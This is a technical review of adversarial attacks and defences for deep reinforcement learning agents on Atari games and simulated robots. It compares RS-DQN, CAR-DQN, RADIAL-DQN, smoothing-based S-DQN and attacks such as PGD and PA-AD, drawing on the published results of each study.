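A plain average over steps gives most of the robustness, provided the loss uses the worst observation around each step. Weighting the steps helps further, but using only the largest error, as the theory recommends, gives the worst CAR-DQN result in Bank Heist and Road Runner.

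### Where the assumption could fail

Li and colleagues supported the assumption with a theorem showing that violations occur only where the attacker can reach a tie for the best action or a point where $Q^*$ jumps. They concluded that violations are extremely rare when observations have many dimensions. This follows only if the ties and jumps are isolated points, but they usually form a boundary. If an agent in a unit square should go left in the left half and right in the right half, an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can cause a violation anywhere in a strip of width 0.02 along the dividing line. The strip covers 2% of the square, whereas the area around a single point would cover only about 0.04%.

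Violations near a tie do little harm, because both actions are almost equally good. They are dangerous when a small difference in position has large consequences, as when a car is next to a wall or an agent is walking past a bomb.

For images, the assumption is also hard to interpret. Most altered frames never occur in the game, so the game doesn't define a best action for them. In practice, a problem arises if one altered image could have come from two real frames that need different actions. At a budget of 1/255, those frames must be within two brightness steps of each other at every pixel, which should be rare in Atari. But Li and colleagues gave their agents single frames instead of stacks of four, and a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The best action may therefore differ for the same frame even when nobody has altered it.

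The training curves fit the assumption well, since CAR-DQN's scores with and without attacks are nearly the same in all four games. They do not show whether the assumption holds under stronger attacks or in environments with more hazards.

### Choosing actions by their guaranteed value

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the trained network alone and changed how the agent reads its outputs. Their method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies within the budget of the observation $\hat{s}$. It computes a guaranteed lower limit on each action's Q-value over all those possible states, and takes the action with the highest one:

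$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(\hat{s},a').$$

Sun and Zheng later trained pessimistic agents using the same principle, whereas CARRL is an add-on to an existing DQN.

In the small network used to illustrate interval bounds, "up" scores 1.2 and "down" scores 1.0, and the agent's choice can depend on how tight the bounds are. With a budget of 0.15, interval bounds give a lowest value of 0.60 for "up" and 0.70 for "down", so the agent would go down. But "up" cannot fall below 0.90, because its two hidden units cannot both reach their minimum at once. Everett and colleagues used linear bounds, which account for inputs that hidden units share and are exact when no hidden unit can switch on or off within the budget. Here they give 0.90 for "up", so the agent goes up.

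CARRL also limits how much the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. The loss is at most the highest upper limit on any action's Q-value minus the lower limit on the chosen action's Q-value. In the example, that is 1.50 − 0.90 = 0.60, although the real loss is never more than 0.10. The guarantee depends on the network's Q-values being correct, and it covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for what the attacker may do later.

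Because the budget can differ for each input, the method suits robots whose sensors measure different quantities. For random noise with a known standard deviation, Everett and colleagues suggest a budget of two standard deviations. They tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle avoiding pedestrians, on CartPole and on Pong, and reported that it recovered much of the performance lost to noise and attacks. Their attacker assumes an ordinary greedy agent, so the tests don't show how well CARRL would perform against an attacker that knows its decision rule.

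CARRL is limited by the network it is applied to. Bounds on an ordinarily trained DQN can be so loose that their order is a poor guide to which action is safest. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN have tighter bounds, but CARRL would seldom change their choice of action, because it agrees with the greedy rule whenever the preferred action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound.

### What a second network can still offer

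These results undermine the main argument for RS-DQN, that robust training must be kept out of the network that learns the Q-values. Three single-network methods withstand PGD attacks at the perturbation budget used in training, and all of them compute their targets from true observations. Successful robust training appears to depend on these clean targets, and a second network is only one way to get them. The related worry about distorted Q-values was justified for SA-DQN, but RADIAL-DQN largely avoids the distortion by using a margin that depends on the Q-values.

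None of the three groups trained a student in their own code, so these results do not show that one network is better than a student. The baselines and attacks also differed, and the single-network agents observed one frame at a time (7,056 numbers), while Fischer and colleagues' attacks altered a stack of four. If the average weight is the same, an attacker with a quarter as many inputs can shift the gap between two actions' values only a quarter as far. A fair test would give both designs the same frames, starting network and bounds.

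A2PD still has a practical advantage, because its student can learn from a recording of 100,000 observations, while SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN all need millions of steps of play with rewards. CARRL needs no training data, but it has to compute bounds before every decision.

WocaR-DQN's central claim also still holds. SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN train the agent to keep choosing the action that is best without an attacker, and CAR-DQN's theory assumes that this action is also best under attack. None of them estimates how much reward the agent would later lose to an attack, so none would learn to take the longer way home to avoid the bomb. The Atari games in these experiments may rarely call for such a detour, which would explain why these methods do so well on them.

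## Whether a second network protects performance on clean observations

The split that Fischer and colleagues introduced may keep robust training from harming the Q-network, but the defender deploys the student, which can play worse than its teacher even without an attack. Designs with extra networks have not kept a larger share of the undefended agent's clean score than robust single networks have.

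### Clean scores relative to each study's own baseline

Raw scores from different studies don't reliably show how much a defence lowers performance. In Road Runner, Fischer and colleagues' undefended DQN scored 9,407, while Liang and colleagues' scored 45,527. The first agent trained for 4 million frames and took stacks of four frames as input, while the second trained for 6 million and took single frames. An RS-DQN student scored 11,920, which is 27% above its own baseline but only 26% of Liang and colleagues' score.

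Even closely related experiments differ in their setup. Li and colleagues had to reimplement WocaR-DQN because its released code used a different environment wrapper, the software that prepares the game's frames and rewards for the agent. Their undefended DQN scored 41,492 in Road Runner.

The table divides each defended agent's clean score by its baseline. For A2PD, the baseline is the score of the student's teacher, and for the others it is the score of the undefended DQN from the same study. The scores for WocaR-DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN come from Liang and colleagues. Pong scores are measured from −21, the lowest possible score.

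| Defence | Networks trained | Freeway | Bank Heist | Pong | Boxing | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-DQN, adversarial training | 2 | 89% | 51% | 92% | 97% | 127% |
| RS-DQN, same defence, attacked while learning | 2 | 100% | 108% | 99% | 84% | 129% |
| RS-DQN, certified | 2 | 99% | 69% | 63% | 94% | 55% |
| A2PD | 2 | 100% | 101% | 100% | 75% | 39% |
| WocaR-DQN | 3 | 92% | 93% | 100% | – | 97% |
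| SA-DQN, relaxation | 1 | 88% | 95% | 100% | – | 98% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1 | 97% | 90% | 100% | – | 98% |
| CAR-DQN, PGD | 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% | – | 120% |
| CAR-DQN, intervals | 1 | 98% | 103% | 100% | – | 119% |

These percentages depend on which score is treated as zero. An agent that always walks forward makes about 21 Freeway crossings. Counting only crossings above that number, the first RS-DQN student kept 69% of its baseline, WocaR-DQN 78%, SA-DQN 69% and RADIAL-DQN 93%.

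Scores on clean observations also depend on who ran the experiment. In Bank Heist, RADIAL-DQN kept 90% of the baseline score when Liang and colleagues trained it and 102% when Li and colleagues did. For WocaR-DQN, the figures were 93% and just under 100%. A difference of a few points between rows from different studies is therefore very weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

### Which losses are clear

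Fischer and colleagues averaged each score over 15 games, which is enough to detect a loss in Freeway and Pong but not in the games with several levels. The adversarially trained student lost 3.7 crossings in Freeway, about 12 standard errors, and 3.5 points in Pong, about 3.3 standard errors. Its loss in Boxing was less than one standard error.

In Bank Heist the certified student scored 51% of the DQN baseline, with a standard error of about 24 percentage points. In Road Runner it scored 127%, with a standard error of 66 points. Neither figure can be distinguished from 100%, so there is no good evidence that the student halved the Bank Heist score or improved on the DQN in Road Runner. Its only clear loss was in Pong. In Freeway and Boxing it scored between 1.5 and 2 standard errors below the baseline.

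Liang and colleagues give both 50 and 1,000 as the number of games behind each average. WocaR-DQN lost 2.8 crossings in Freeway and 88 points in Bank Heist, and both losses are more than 20 standard errors even with 50 games. Its Road Runner loss is about 1.8 standard errors with 50 games and 8 with 1,000. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also had clear losses in Freeway and Bank Heist.

These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, which may be larger. The first two rows of the table come from the same defence, but one student had a clear loss in Freeway and the other in Boxing. The attack during learning may account for part of this, though it is hard to see why an attack would raise the clean Freeway score from 29.3 to 32.9.

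In Road Runner, CAR-DQN achieved 120% of the undefended DQN's score, a lead of 6 standard errors. Robustness may not be the cause, because the robust agents trained for 4.5 million more steps than the undefended DQN. Li and colleagues also trained a DQN on the average Bellman error, without any attack, and it scored 43,795. The interval version of CAR-DQN scored 13% more than that agent, a lead of about 2.4 standard errors.

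Ordinary training choices can reduce clean performance more than a defence does. When Li and colleagues switched the training loss of an undefended DQN to squared Bellman error, it scored 30,620 in Road Runner and only 21.8 in Freeway.

### Whether the split is responsible

Fischer and colleagues justified the split by stating that adversarial training severely hurts the Q-network's performance, citing work by Behzadan and Munir and by Pattanaik and colleagues. Those experiments only partly support the claim, because Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered nearly all their clean performance at the lower attack rates. Fischer and colleagues did not use their defence to train a Q-network without a student, so their clean scores compare a defended student with an undefended DQN.

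They did run one closer comparison, in which both designs faced the reversed PGD attack while learning. The table gives the clean scores afterwards.

| Game | DQN attacked while learning | RS-DQN attacked while learning | RS-DQN's lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21.73 | 32.93 | 23.6 |
| Bank Heist | 220.00 | 238.66 | 0.2 |
| Pong | 20.46 | 19.73 | −2.0 |
| Boxing | 84.80 | 80.67 | −0.9 |
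| Road Runner | 7,066.67 | 12,106.67 | 1.1 |

On clean observations, RS-DQN clearly outscored the DQN only in Freeway. The DQN scored between 21 and 23 in every Freeway test, attacked or not, so it had probably learned to walk forward regardless of the screen. There is no sign in the other games that the second network protected clean performance, and in Pong the DQN did slightly better. RS-DQN's advantage in Freeway could be due to its student network or its adversarial training, since the DQN had neither.

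The comparison may also be slightly unfair to RS-DQN, because Fischer and colleagues tuned the training settings by hand until a DQN learned quickly, then reused them for RS-DQN with a few additions. A student network with settings tuned for it might have lost less performance.

Liang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on whether extra networks help, because all three of their defended agents are robust and share a baseline. Averaged over the four games, WocaR-DQN kept 95.5% of the undefended score, SA-DQN 95.4% and RADIAL-DQN 96.4%. WocaR-DQN's three networks were no better than one at preserving clean performance, although they improved the score under PA-AD. In Li and colleagues' reruns on Bank Heist, WocaR-DQN scored 1,315 on clean observations, between SA-DQN's 1,236 and RADIAL-DQN's 1,342.

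Li and colleagues also observed that the clean scores of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in Bank Heist tended to fall as robust training went on. They attributed the decline to a conflict between the robustness objectives and the ordinary loss. WocaR-DQN applies the robustness penalty to its deployed network but not to its ordinary one, and keeping the ordinary network intact evidently does not stop the deployed one from getting worse.

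### The missing comparison

A fair test, with the same starting network, architecture, frames, training steps and attack throughout, would need four agents to separate the possible causes:

1. An ordinary DQN that continues training without a defence.
2. A single Q-network trained on altered inputs, with targets computed from true observations.
3. A student that copies the Q-network on true observations only.
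4. A student that copies the Q-network on altered observations, as in RS-DQN.

The gap between agents 1 and 3 would measure the performance lost to imitation, and the gap between agents 3 and 4 would measure the performance lost by making the student robust. Comparing agents 2 and 4 would show whether the second network helps. Fischer et al., Liang et al. and Li et al. did not run this test. Fischer et al. had agent 4 and an undefended DQN, while CAR-DQN trained with PGD is close to agent 2.

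Testing the Q-network that trained alongside the student would help explain the student's loss of performance, with almost no extra work. Fischer and colleagues noted that either network could play the game after training, but reported scores only for the student. If the Q-network scored 33 in Freeway and the student 29, the loss would come from imperfect imitation. If both scored 29, the more likely cause would be the experience that the student collected.

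Each design would also need several training runs. The two RS-DQN agents in Freeway differ by 3.6 crossings. If that gap is typical, five runs per design would leave a standard error of about 1.6 crossings on the difference between designs. RADIAL-DQN's Freeway loss was only 0.9 crossings, so five runs per design could miss a loss of that size.

### Whether robustness has to cost anything

If CAR-DQN's consistency assumption holds, some policy is robust to adversarial observations without scoring lower on clean ones. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extended the analysis to methods that train a policy directly.

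*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) reported that training often fails to find such a policy even where one exists in theory. Several of the CAR-DQN researchers took part in this study. Li, Lv and colleagues trained PPO agents on four simulated robots, some for ordinary return and others for return against the strongest attacker. They also tested their own method, BAR-PPO, which uses a gentler attacker. The table gives clean returns and the lowest average return under six attacks.

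| Robot | Ordinary PPO, clean | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Worst-case training, clean | Worst-case training, attacked | BAR-PPO, clean | BAR-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

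Worst-case training cut the clean return by 32% on Hopper and 72% on HalfCheetah, with Walker2d and Ant in between. Li and colleagues attribute this to the path that training takes. Suppose three policies lie in a row, with clean returns of 5, 7 and 10 and attacked returns of 4, 1 and 9. Ordinary training can move from the first policy to the third, which is best on both measures, because the clean return rises at each step. Worst-case training stays at the first policy because moving to the second would lower the attacked return from 4 to 1.

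In a toy problem designed to satisfy the consistency assumption, about a third of starting policies ended up in a poor solution of this kind. The Hopper results fit the same explanation, since one attack raised the worst-case-trained agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. The agent had apparently settled on behaviour so poor that disrupting it helped.

BAR-PPO trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as it can, rather than one that minimises the return. It also trains on the ordinary objective, which appears to account for most of the recovery in clean return. When Li and colleagues added that objective to worst-case training and kept the strongest attacker, HalfCheetah's clean return rose to 4,997, slightly above BAR-PPO's. BAR-PPO's gentler attacker mattered more for robustness, nearly tripling HalfCheetah's lowest return under attack.

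All of this used a single policy network and no student. It is consistent with the results for Q-networks, where RADIAL-DQN keeps most of the weight on the ordinary loss. RS-DQN's Q-network also keeps learning from the ordinary objective, but its student learns from that objective only indirectly, through distillation from the Q-network.

The explanation does not apply directly to Q-learning. PPO changes a policy to raise its return, whereas a DQN fits value targets. In SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN, the attacker does not affect those targets, so the valleys in the example need not arise in the same form. WocaR-DQN is more exposed to the problem because half of its final target comes from the worst-attack value.

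Two lessons from the PPO results probably carry over to Q-learning. Training may fail to find a robust policy that loses no performance on clean observations, even if one exists, and focusing on the worst case can make the search harder. In Road Runner, CAR-DQN scored 25,160 on clean observations when it trained only on the largest error in each batch, and 49,500 when it weighted all the errors. The CAR-DQN study attributed the difference to wasted training data, which is a simpler explanation than a trap. The PPO results are therefore a reason to test for similar traps in Q-learning, but not evidence that they occur there.

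### What newer distillation studies suggest about students

A student network can perform at least as well as the teacher it was distilled from. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* tested students in environments that neither they nor their teachers had seen. In one task, a robot arm reached for a target from new shoulder positions. A single student averaged a return of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for ten students acting on their average output and 0.98 for a hundred. All three scored 1.17 in the training positions, so using more students helped only in new ones.

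The student's training data also affected its performance. When the arm's starting poses were more varied, a student that learned only from the teacher's usual trajectories averaged 0.39 in new positions. Adding trajectories from random starting poses raised this to 0.49. In a grid world with four rooms, ten students trained on varied data did significantly better than the original agent in unseen layouts, and collecting the data took only about 12% more environment steps.

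This supports one explanation for A2PD's losses in Boxing and Road Runner, where the students learned from recordings of a skilled teacher's play. More varied recordings might reduce those losses, and the teacher could label them without any attack.

Better performance in new environments differs from robustness to attack, because an attacker looks for the input on which the students' average is most wrong, whereas a new shoulder position is not chosen to cause failure. Averaging helps against an attack only if the students don't share that weakness. A hundred students also take about a hundred times as much computation per decision as one.

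The choice of teacher may also reduce performance on clean observations. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) asked why, in image classification, a more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student and sometimes makes the student worse. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six robust training methods, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. They found 8,979 such images for a small network, MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

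Their theory is that a confident teacher harms the student on images the student cannot learn robustly. Suppose that, with the features it has, the student can do no better than a probability of 0.5 for the correct label. If the teacher also gives 0.5, there is no error to correct. If the teacher gives 0.99, training keeps pushing the student to close the gap, which the student can do only by memorising noise in that image. Lee and Chung found that a teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well.

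RS-DQN trains its student on only the Q-network's highest-valued action, even when two actions are nearly tied. Softer labels might therefore help in states where the student cannot distinguish the better action. However, Fischer and colleagues had less success with the softer KL loss, and their teacher was not a larger robust model. Memorisation is more likely to be a problem for A2PD, which reuses a fixed recording, than for RS-DQN, whose buffer keeps receiving new frames.

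Distillation may also reduce the cost of certification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first trained a teacher on attacked images and then trained a student of the same architecture with the loss

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\right) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

The first term in AD-CERT's loss trains the student's probabilities on an attacked image to match the teacher's on the original, and the second is the usual interval loss. AD-CERT improved certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method in which the student copies the teacher's internal features.

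The certified RS-DQN student also combined imitation with an interval loss, but its teacher was undefended, and training was meant to end with all the weight on the interval loss. Melis and colleagues cite earlier findings that too much emphasis on bounds reduces clean accuracy, which may partly explain the student's poor Pong score. A natural next experiment would be to train an RS-DQN student with PGD, then use it as the teacher for a certified student, keeping some weight on imitation throughout.

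The analogy with image classification is limited because the Q-network's labels can change during training and each move affects what the agent sees next. A five-percentage-point gain in certified accuracy therefore doesn't imply any particular gain in game score. A student that agrees with its teacher slightly more often could still lose points if its remaining mistakes come just as the ball reaches the paddle.

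## Whether the robustness gains hold against stronger attacks

An agent's score under one attack is only an upper bound on its score under the worst possible attack. An agent that scores 18 in Pong under PGD could still score −21 under a stronger attack, because PGD may have missed the pixel changes that matter or caused harmless mistakes when it could have caused ones that lose points.

### From one gradient step to the total reward

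In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compared attacks on undefended DQNs at budgets of about a twentieth of a brightness step in Pong and an eighth in Road Runner. Without an attack, the agents scored 21 in Pong and 46,278 in Road Runner. Each score in the table is an average over 1,000 games.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What the attacker tries to do | Pong | Road Runner |
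|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | No particular aim | 21 | 44,725 |
| MinBest | Weights | Make the preferred action less likely, in one FGSM step | −10 | 17,012 |
| MinBest with momentum | Weights | The same, in ten steps | −14 | 15,823 |
| MinQ | Weights | Cause the action with the lowest Q-value, in ten steps | 14 | 5,765 |
| SA-RL | Practice against the agent | Lower the total reward by choosing every pixel change | 20 | 43,615 |
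| PA-AD | Weights and practice | Lower the total reward by choosing which action to cause | −21 | 0 |

Extra gradient steps helped the attacks only a little here. MinQ, which follows Pattanaik and colleagues' idea of steering the agent to its worst action, did much more damage than MinBest in Road Runner and much less in Pong. With such a small budget, MinQ may often be unable to force the worst action in Pong.

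SA-RL has the right objective, yet it did hardly more damage than noise. Its attacker has to learn a separate change for each of the 28,224 inputs. PA-AD (short for policy adversarial actor director) makes the problem smaller by splitting the attacker in two. The director is a reinforcement learning agent that sees the true state and names an action for the victim to take. Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The actor learns nothing. It searches the permitted set for an observation at which the named action $\hat{a}$ leads the others by as much as possible:

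$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)}\left[\pi(\hat{a}\mid\tilde{s}) - \max_{a\neq\hat{a}}\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the softmax of the victim's Q-values. The director therefore chooses among at most 18 actions in an Atari game. In the published implementation, the actor takes a single FGSM step, and the director trains for 5 million frames against a DQN.

A trained director can learn to wait until an attack does more damage. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one branch ends the game with 5 points and the other leads to a second fork, worth 10 points one way and nothing the other. Without an attack, the agent gets 10. MinBest and PGD push it off its preferred action at the first fork, so it gets 5. The director can leave it alone at the first fork and interfere only at the second, so the agent gets nothing. Sun, Zheng and colleagues used a similar example to prove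 that MinBest can miss the strongest attack, and they proved the same for MinQ.

Planning partly explains why agents that withstand PGD can fall to PA-AD. In Liang and colleagues' tests at a budget of 3/255, RADIAL-DQN kept 86% of its clean Road Runner score under PGD and 3% under PA-AD. It kept only 19% under MinBest, which does not plan ahead, so most of the gap comes from PGD's poor search. The further drop from 19% to 3% is better evidence that planning strengthens the attack, if PA-AD's actor also took one FGSM step in those tests.

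Training against one learned attacker does not guarantee protection from another. On the simulated robot Ant, a PPO agent trained in alternation with an SA-RL attacker scored 5,359 on clean observations and 3,765 under SA-RL, but only 220 under PA-AD. An agent trained in alternation with PA-AD scored 2,986 against that attacker.

PA-AD does not always find the worst case either. At 3/255, SA-DQN's Road Runner score was lower under MinBest (4,214) than under PA-AD (5,516). Li and colleagues found that an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper scored 823 under PA-AD and 79 under SA-RL, while on Ant PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL. In theory, PA-AD is guaranteed to find the strongest attack only if the director learns perfectly and the actor solves its search exactly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that training may not achieve this in large environments, and for the robots they reported the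 strongest of 50 trained attackers. The lowest score across several attacks is therefore a better estimate of the worst case than the score under any single attack.

### An attack built for smoothed agents

An attack can also fail because it does not match how the defended agent makes decisions. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) found this problem in tests of randomised smoothing, the method CROP uses to average over noisy copies of an observation. The CROP experiments attacked smoothed DQNs with ordinary PGD, which computes its gradient at the noise-free observation, but a smoothed agent acts only on noisy copies. A perturbation that works on the noise-free image may lose its effect once the agent adds noise.

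Smoothing an existing network also ruined its play. Smoothed versions of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lost every point in Pong even without an attack. In Freeway they made 22.2 crossings, about as many as an agent that always walks forward.

S-DQN was Sun, Gao and Weng's remedy. They placed a second network, a denoiser $D$, in front of a pretrained Q-network and trained only the denoiser. This is another way to divide the work between networks, because the second network cleans the input and the original Q-network still ranks the actions. For an observation $s$ and its noisy copy $\tilde{s}$, the loss is

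$$L = \lambda_1 \frac{1}{N}\|D(\tilde{s}) - s\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\, H\!\left(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(D(\tilde{s}),a)\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $H$ is the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The first term teaches the denoiser to restore the image, and the second teaches it to preserve whatever the Q-network needs to value the action correctly. The target uses the true next observation, as in the single-network defences that work. Training took 300,000 frames, or about 12 hours.

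When playing, the agent makes many noisy copies of the observation, cleans each one and lets the Q-network vote for an action on each. The vote also gives a certificate. If the two leading actions have vote shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

can alter the winner. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a length of only 0.116 after an allowance for sampling error. The usual one-step change to every pixel of a frame has a length of 0.33, so the certificate does not cover it.

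To test S-DQN properly, Sun, Gao and Weng built the smoothed attack, which adds fresh noise to the observation before computing each gradient so that the perturbation works on noisy images. They applied this to PGD and PA-AD, producing S-PGD and S-PA-AD. The table shows scores for S-DQN with an undefended DQN behind the denoiser, at an attack budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. Each score under attack is an average of five games.

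| Game | Clean | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| Road Runner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent looked almost invulnerable to ordinary PGD in Freeway, but S-PGD cut its score to 6.6 crossings. S-PGD also lowered the score more than S-PA-AD did, by more than four standard errors, so accounting for the noise mattered more against this agent than planning ahead. S-PGD draws only one noisy copy per gradient step, so an attack that averaged the gradient over many copies might lower the scores further.

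S-DQN did much better with RADIAL-DQN behind the denoiser. The next table compares this combination with RADIAL-DQN alone at the same budget. The combination was tested against the smoothed attacks, and RADIAL-DQN against the ordinary ones.

| Game and agent | Clean | PGD or S-PGD | PA-AD or S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
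| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 32.6 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| Freeway, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 33.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN | 39,620 | 620 | 3,560 |
| Road Runner, S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN | 39,380 | 13,020 | 11,220 |

Five games are enough to establish differences this large in Pong and Freeway. The budget favours S-DQN, however, because Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL-DQN's training around a budget of 1/255. At 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, RADIAL-DQN alone had an average normalised score of 0.947 under PGD, slightly higher than the combination's 0.928 under S-PGD. The denoiser and the vote helped the agent withstand larger budgets but gave no advantage at the small end of the range.

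### Changes that the budget does not describe

All these attacks limit how much each pixel may change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested what happens when the whole picture changes in some simple way instead. The changes were brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a slight change of perspective. None of them requires any knowledge of the agent. Korkmaz measured the damage as

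$$I = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{changed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}},$$

so 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lost at least 80% of the available score in 23 of 24 tests, which covered all six changes in both Bank Heist and Pong. The exception was blur in Bank Heist, which hardly affected SA-DQN. A rotation of 1.4 degrees was enough to cause a loss this large in Bank Heist. These results do not contradict the agents' certificates, because shifting an image by one pixel can change the pixels at the edge of a bright object by far more than one brightness step.

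Korkmaz went further and concluded that ordinary training produces sturdier agents than robust training does. The 24 tests do not support this, because Korkmaz chose the strength of each change to break ordinary agents, which lost at least 96% in every test. SA-DQN's resistance to blur is evidence against the conclusion. Tests that varied the strength support it better. Raising the brightness setting to anywhere between 3.1 and 20 made the robustly trained agent collapse but left the ordinary one nearly unharmed. Robust training can therefore make an agent more fragile to some changes, though not all.

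Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves the agent exposed to broad changes such as brightness. The supporting analysis measured the detail in the altered images rather than what the networks respond to, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, also from 2023, cites evidence that robustly trained agents learn some of the same fragile features as ordinary ones, which lets an attacker harm them without access to their weights. It proposes detecting harmful changes instead of training the agent to ignore them.

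### The test that RS-DQN and A2PD most need

Fischer et al. and Qu et al. tested their students only with attacks that follow the student's own gradients and treat each decision separately. PA-AD appeared after both defences. Korkmaz tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, and Sun, Gao and Weng also tested WocaR-DQN, but neither work included RS-DQN or A2PD.

PA-AD would be an obvious next test, but it would not settle the suspicion that A2PD masks gradients, because the actor in PA-AD also follows the victim's gradients. If those gradients point in a poor direction, the actor will fail to cause the most harmful action even when the director has chosen it.

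A tester can check whether the student's gradients are misleading by attacking it with perturbations computed on the undefended teacher. The tester would run PGD on the teacher at every frame, show the altered frame to the student, and compare the resulting score with the student's score under PGD on its own gradients. An attacker who has the student's weights should do at least as much damage as one who has only the teacher's. If the teacher's perturbations do more damage, the student's gradients are misleading and its published score is too high. For example, if the student scores 20 in Pong under PGD on its own gradients and 5 under PGD on the teacher's, its score under the worst attack is at most about 5.

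Such perturbations may well work, since most perturbations transferred between Behzadan and Munir's two Q-networks, and an RS-DQN student shares its teacher's architecture and replay buffer. A2PD's student is smaller than its Rainbow teacher, which may weaken the effect. Without a control, such as a student distilled from the same teacher with ordinary cross-entropy, a high score could therefore reflect poor transfer rather than robustness. If the perturbations defeat the control but not the robust student, the defence has probably improved robustness.

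The certified RS-DQN student needs to be tested against stronger attacks only on observations where its action is not certified. Without Fischer and colleagues' code or models, testing either kind of RS-DQN student would mean training it again.

### RoAd-RL and the problem of comparable tests

A shared set of attacks would make such tests easier to compare. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released a software library for this purpose in *RoAd-RL*. It includes the FGSM, PGD and JSMA attacks and seven defences that alter the observation before it reaches the trained network. Mohan et al. tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight measurements, and in a highway driving simulation with 25 measurements.

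For each combination, they averaged the score over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided the average by the clean score, so 1 means no loss. The table gives the results for the DQN in LunarLander with some of the defences.

| Attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Rounding to 4 bits | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −2.019 |
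| JSMA | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.431 | −2.027 |

Averaging recent observations helped slightly against FGSM and PGD. Rounding and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces each suspicious observation with an older one, and in LunarLander an outdated observation can apparently be worse than an altered one. In the highway environment, the same algorithm without a defence lost at most about 3% to any attack.

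FGSM again did more damage than PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggested that a single gradient step is enough to cross a sensitive boundary, but this does not explain why ten steps would do less damage. A more likely reason is that their PGD, like Qu and colleagues', divides the budget evenly among its steps, so it may not move an input as far as FGSM does.

The library's attacks are also not adapted to the defence, because they receive the observation and the trained policy but not the defence that will process the altered observation. The smoothed attack exposed the same weakness in earlier tests of smoothed agents. An attacker who allowed for averaging might eliminate its small gain. Mohan and colleagues list adversarial training and certified defences as future work, and the benchmark includes neither PA-AD nor any Atari game. It cannot yet be used to rank the defences that train a second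 network.

### How strong a training attack should be

Stronger attacks are better for testing but can be worse for training, because an agent that always faces a crippling attack may never discover how to earn a reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. A strong attack near the bridge teaches the agent to avoid it when there is another route, but makes the task impossible when the bridge is the only route.

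Their solution varies the strength from state to state. An attack is allowed only if an agent adapted to it could still achieve

$$Q_{\mathrm{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{\mathrm{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

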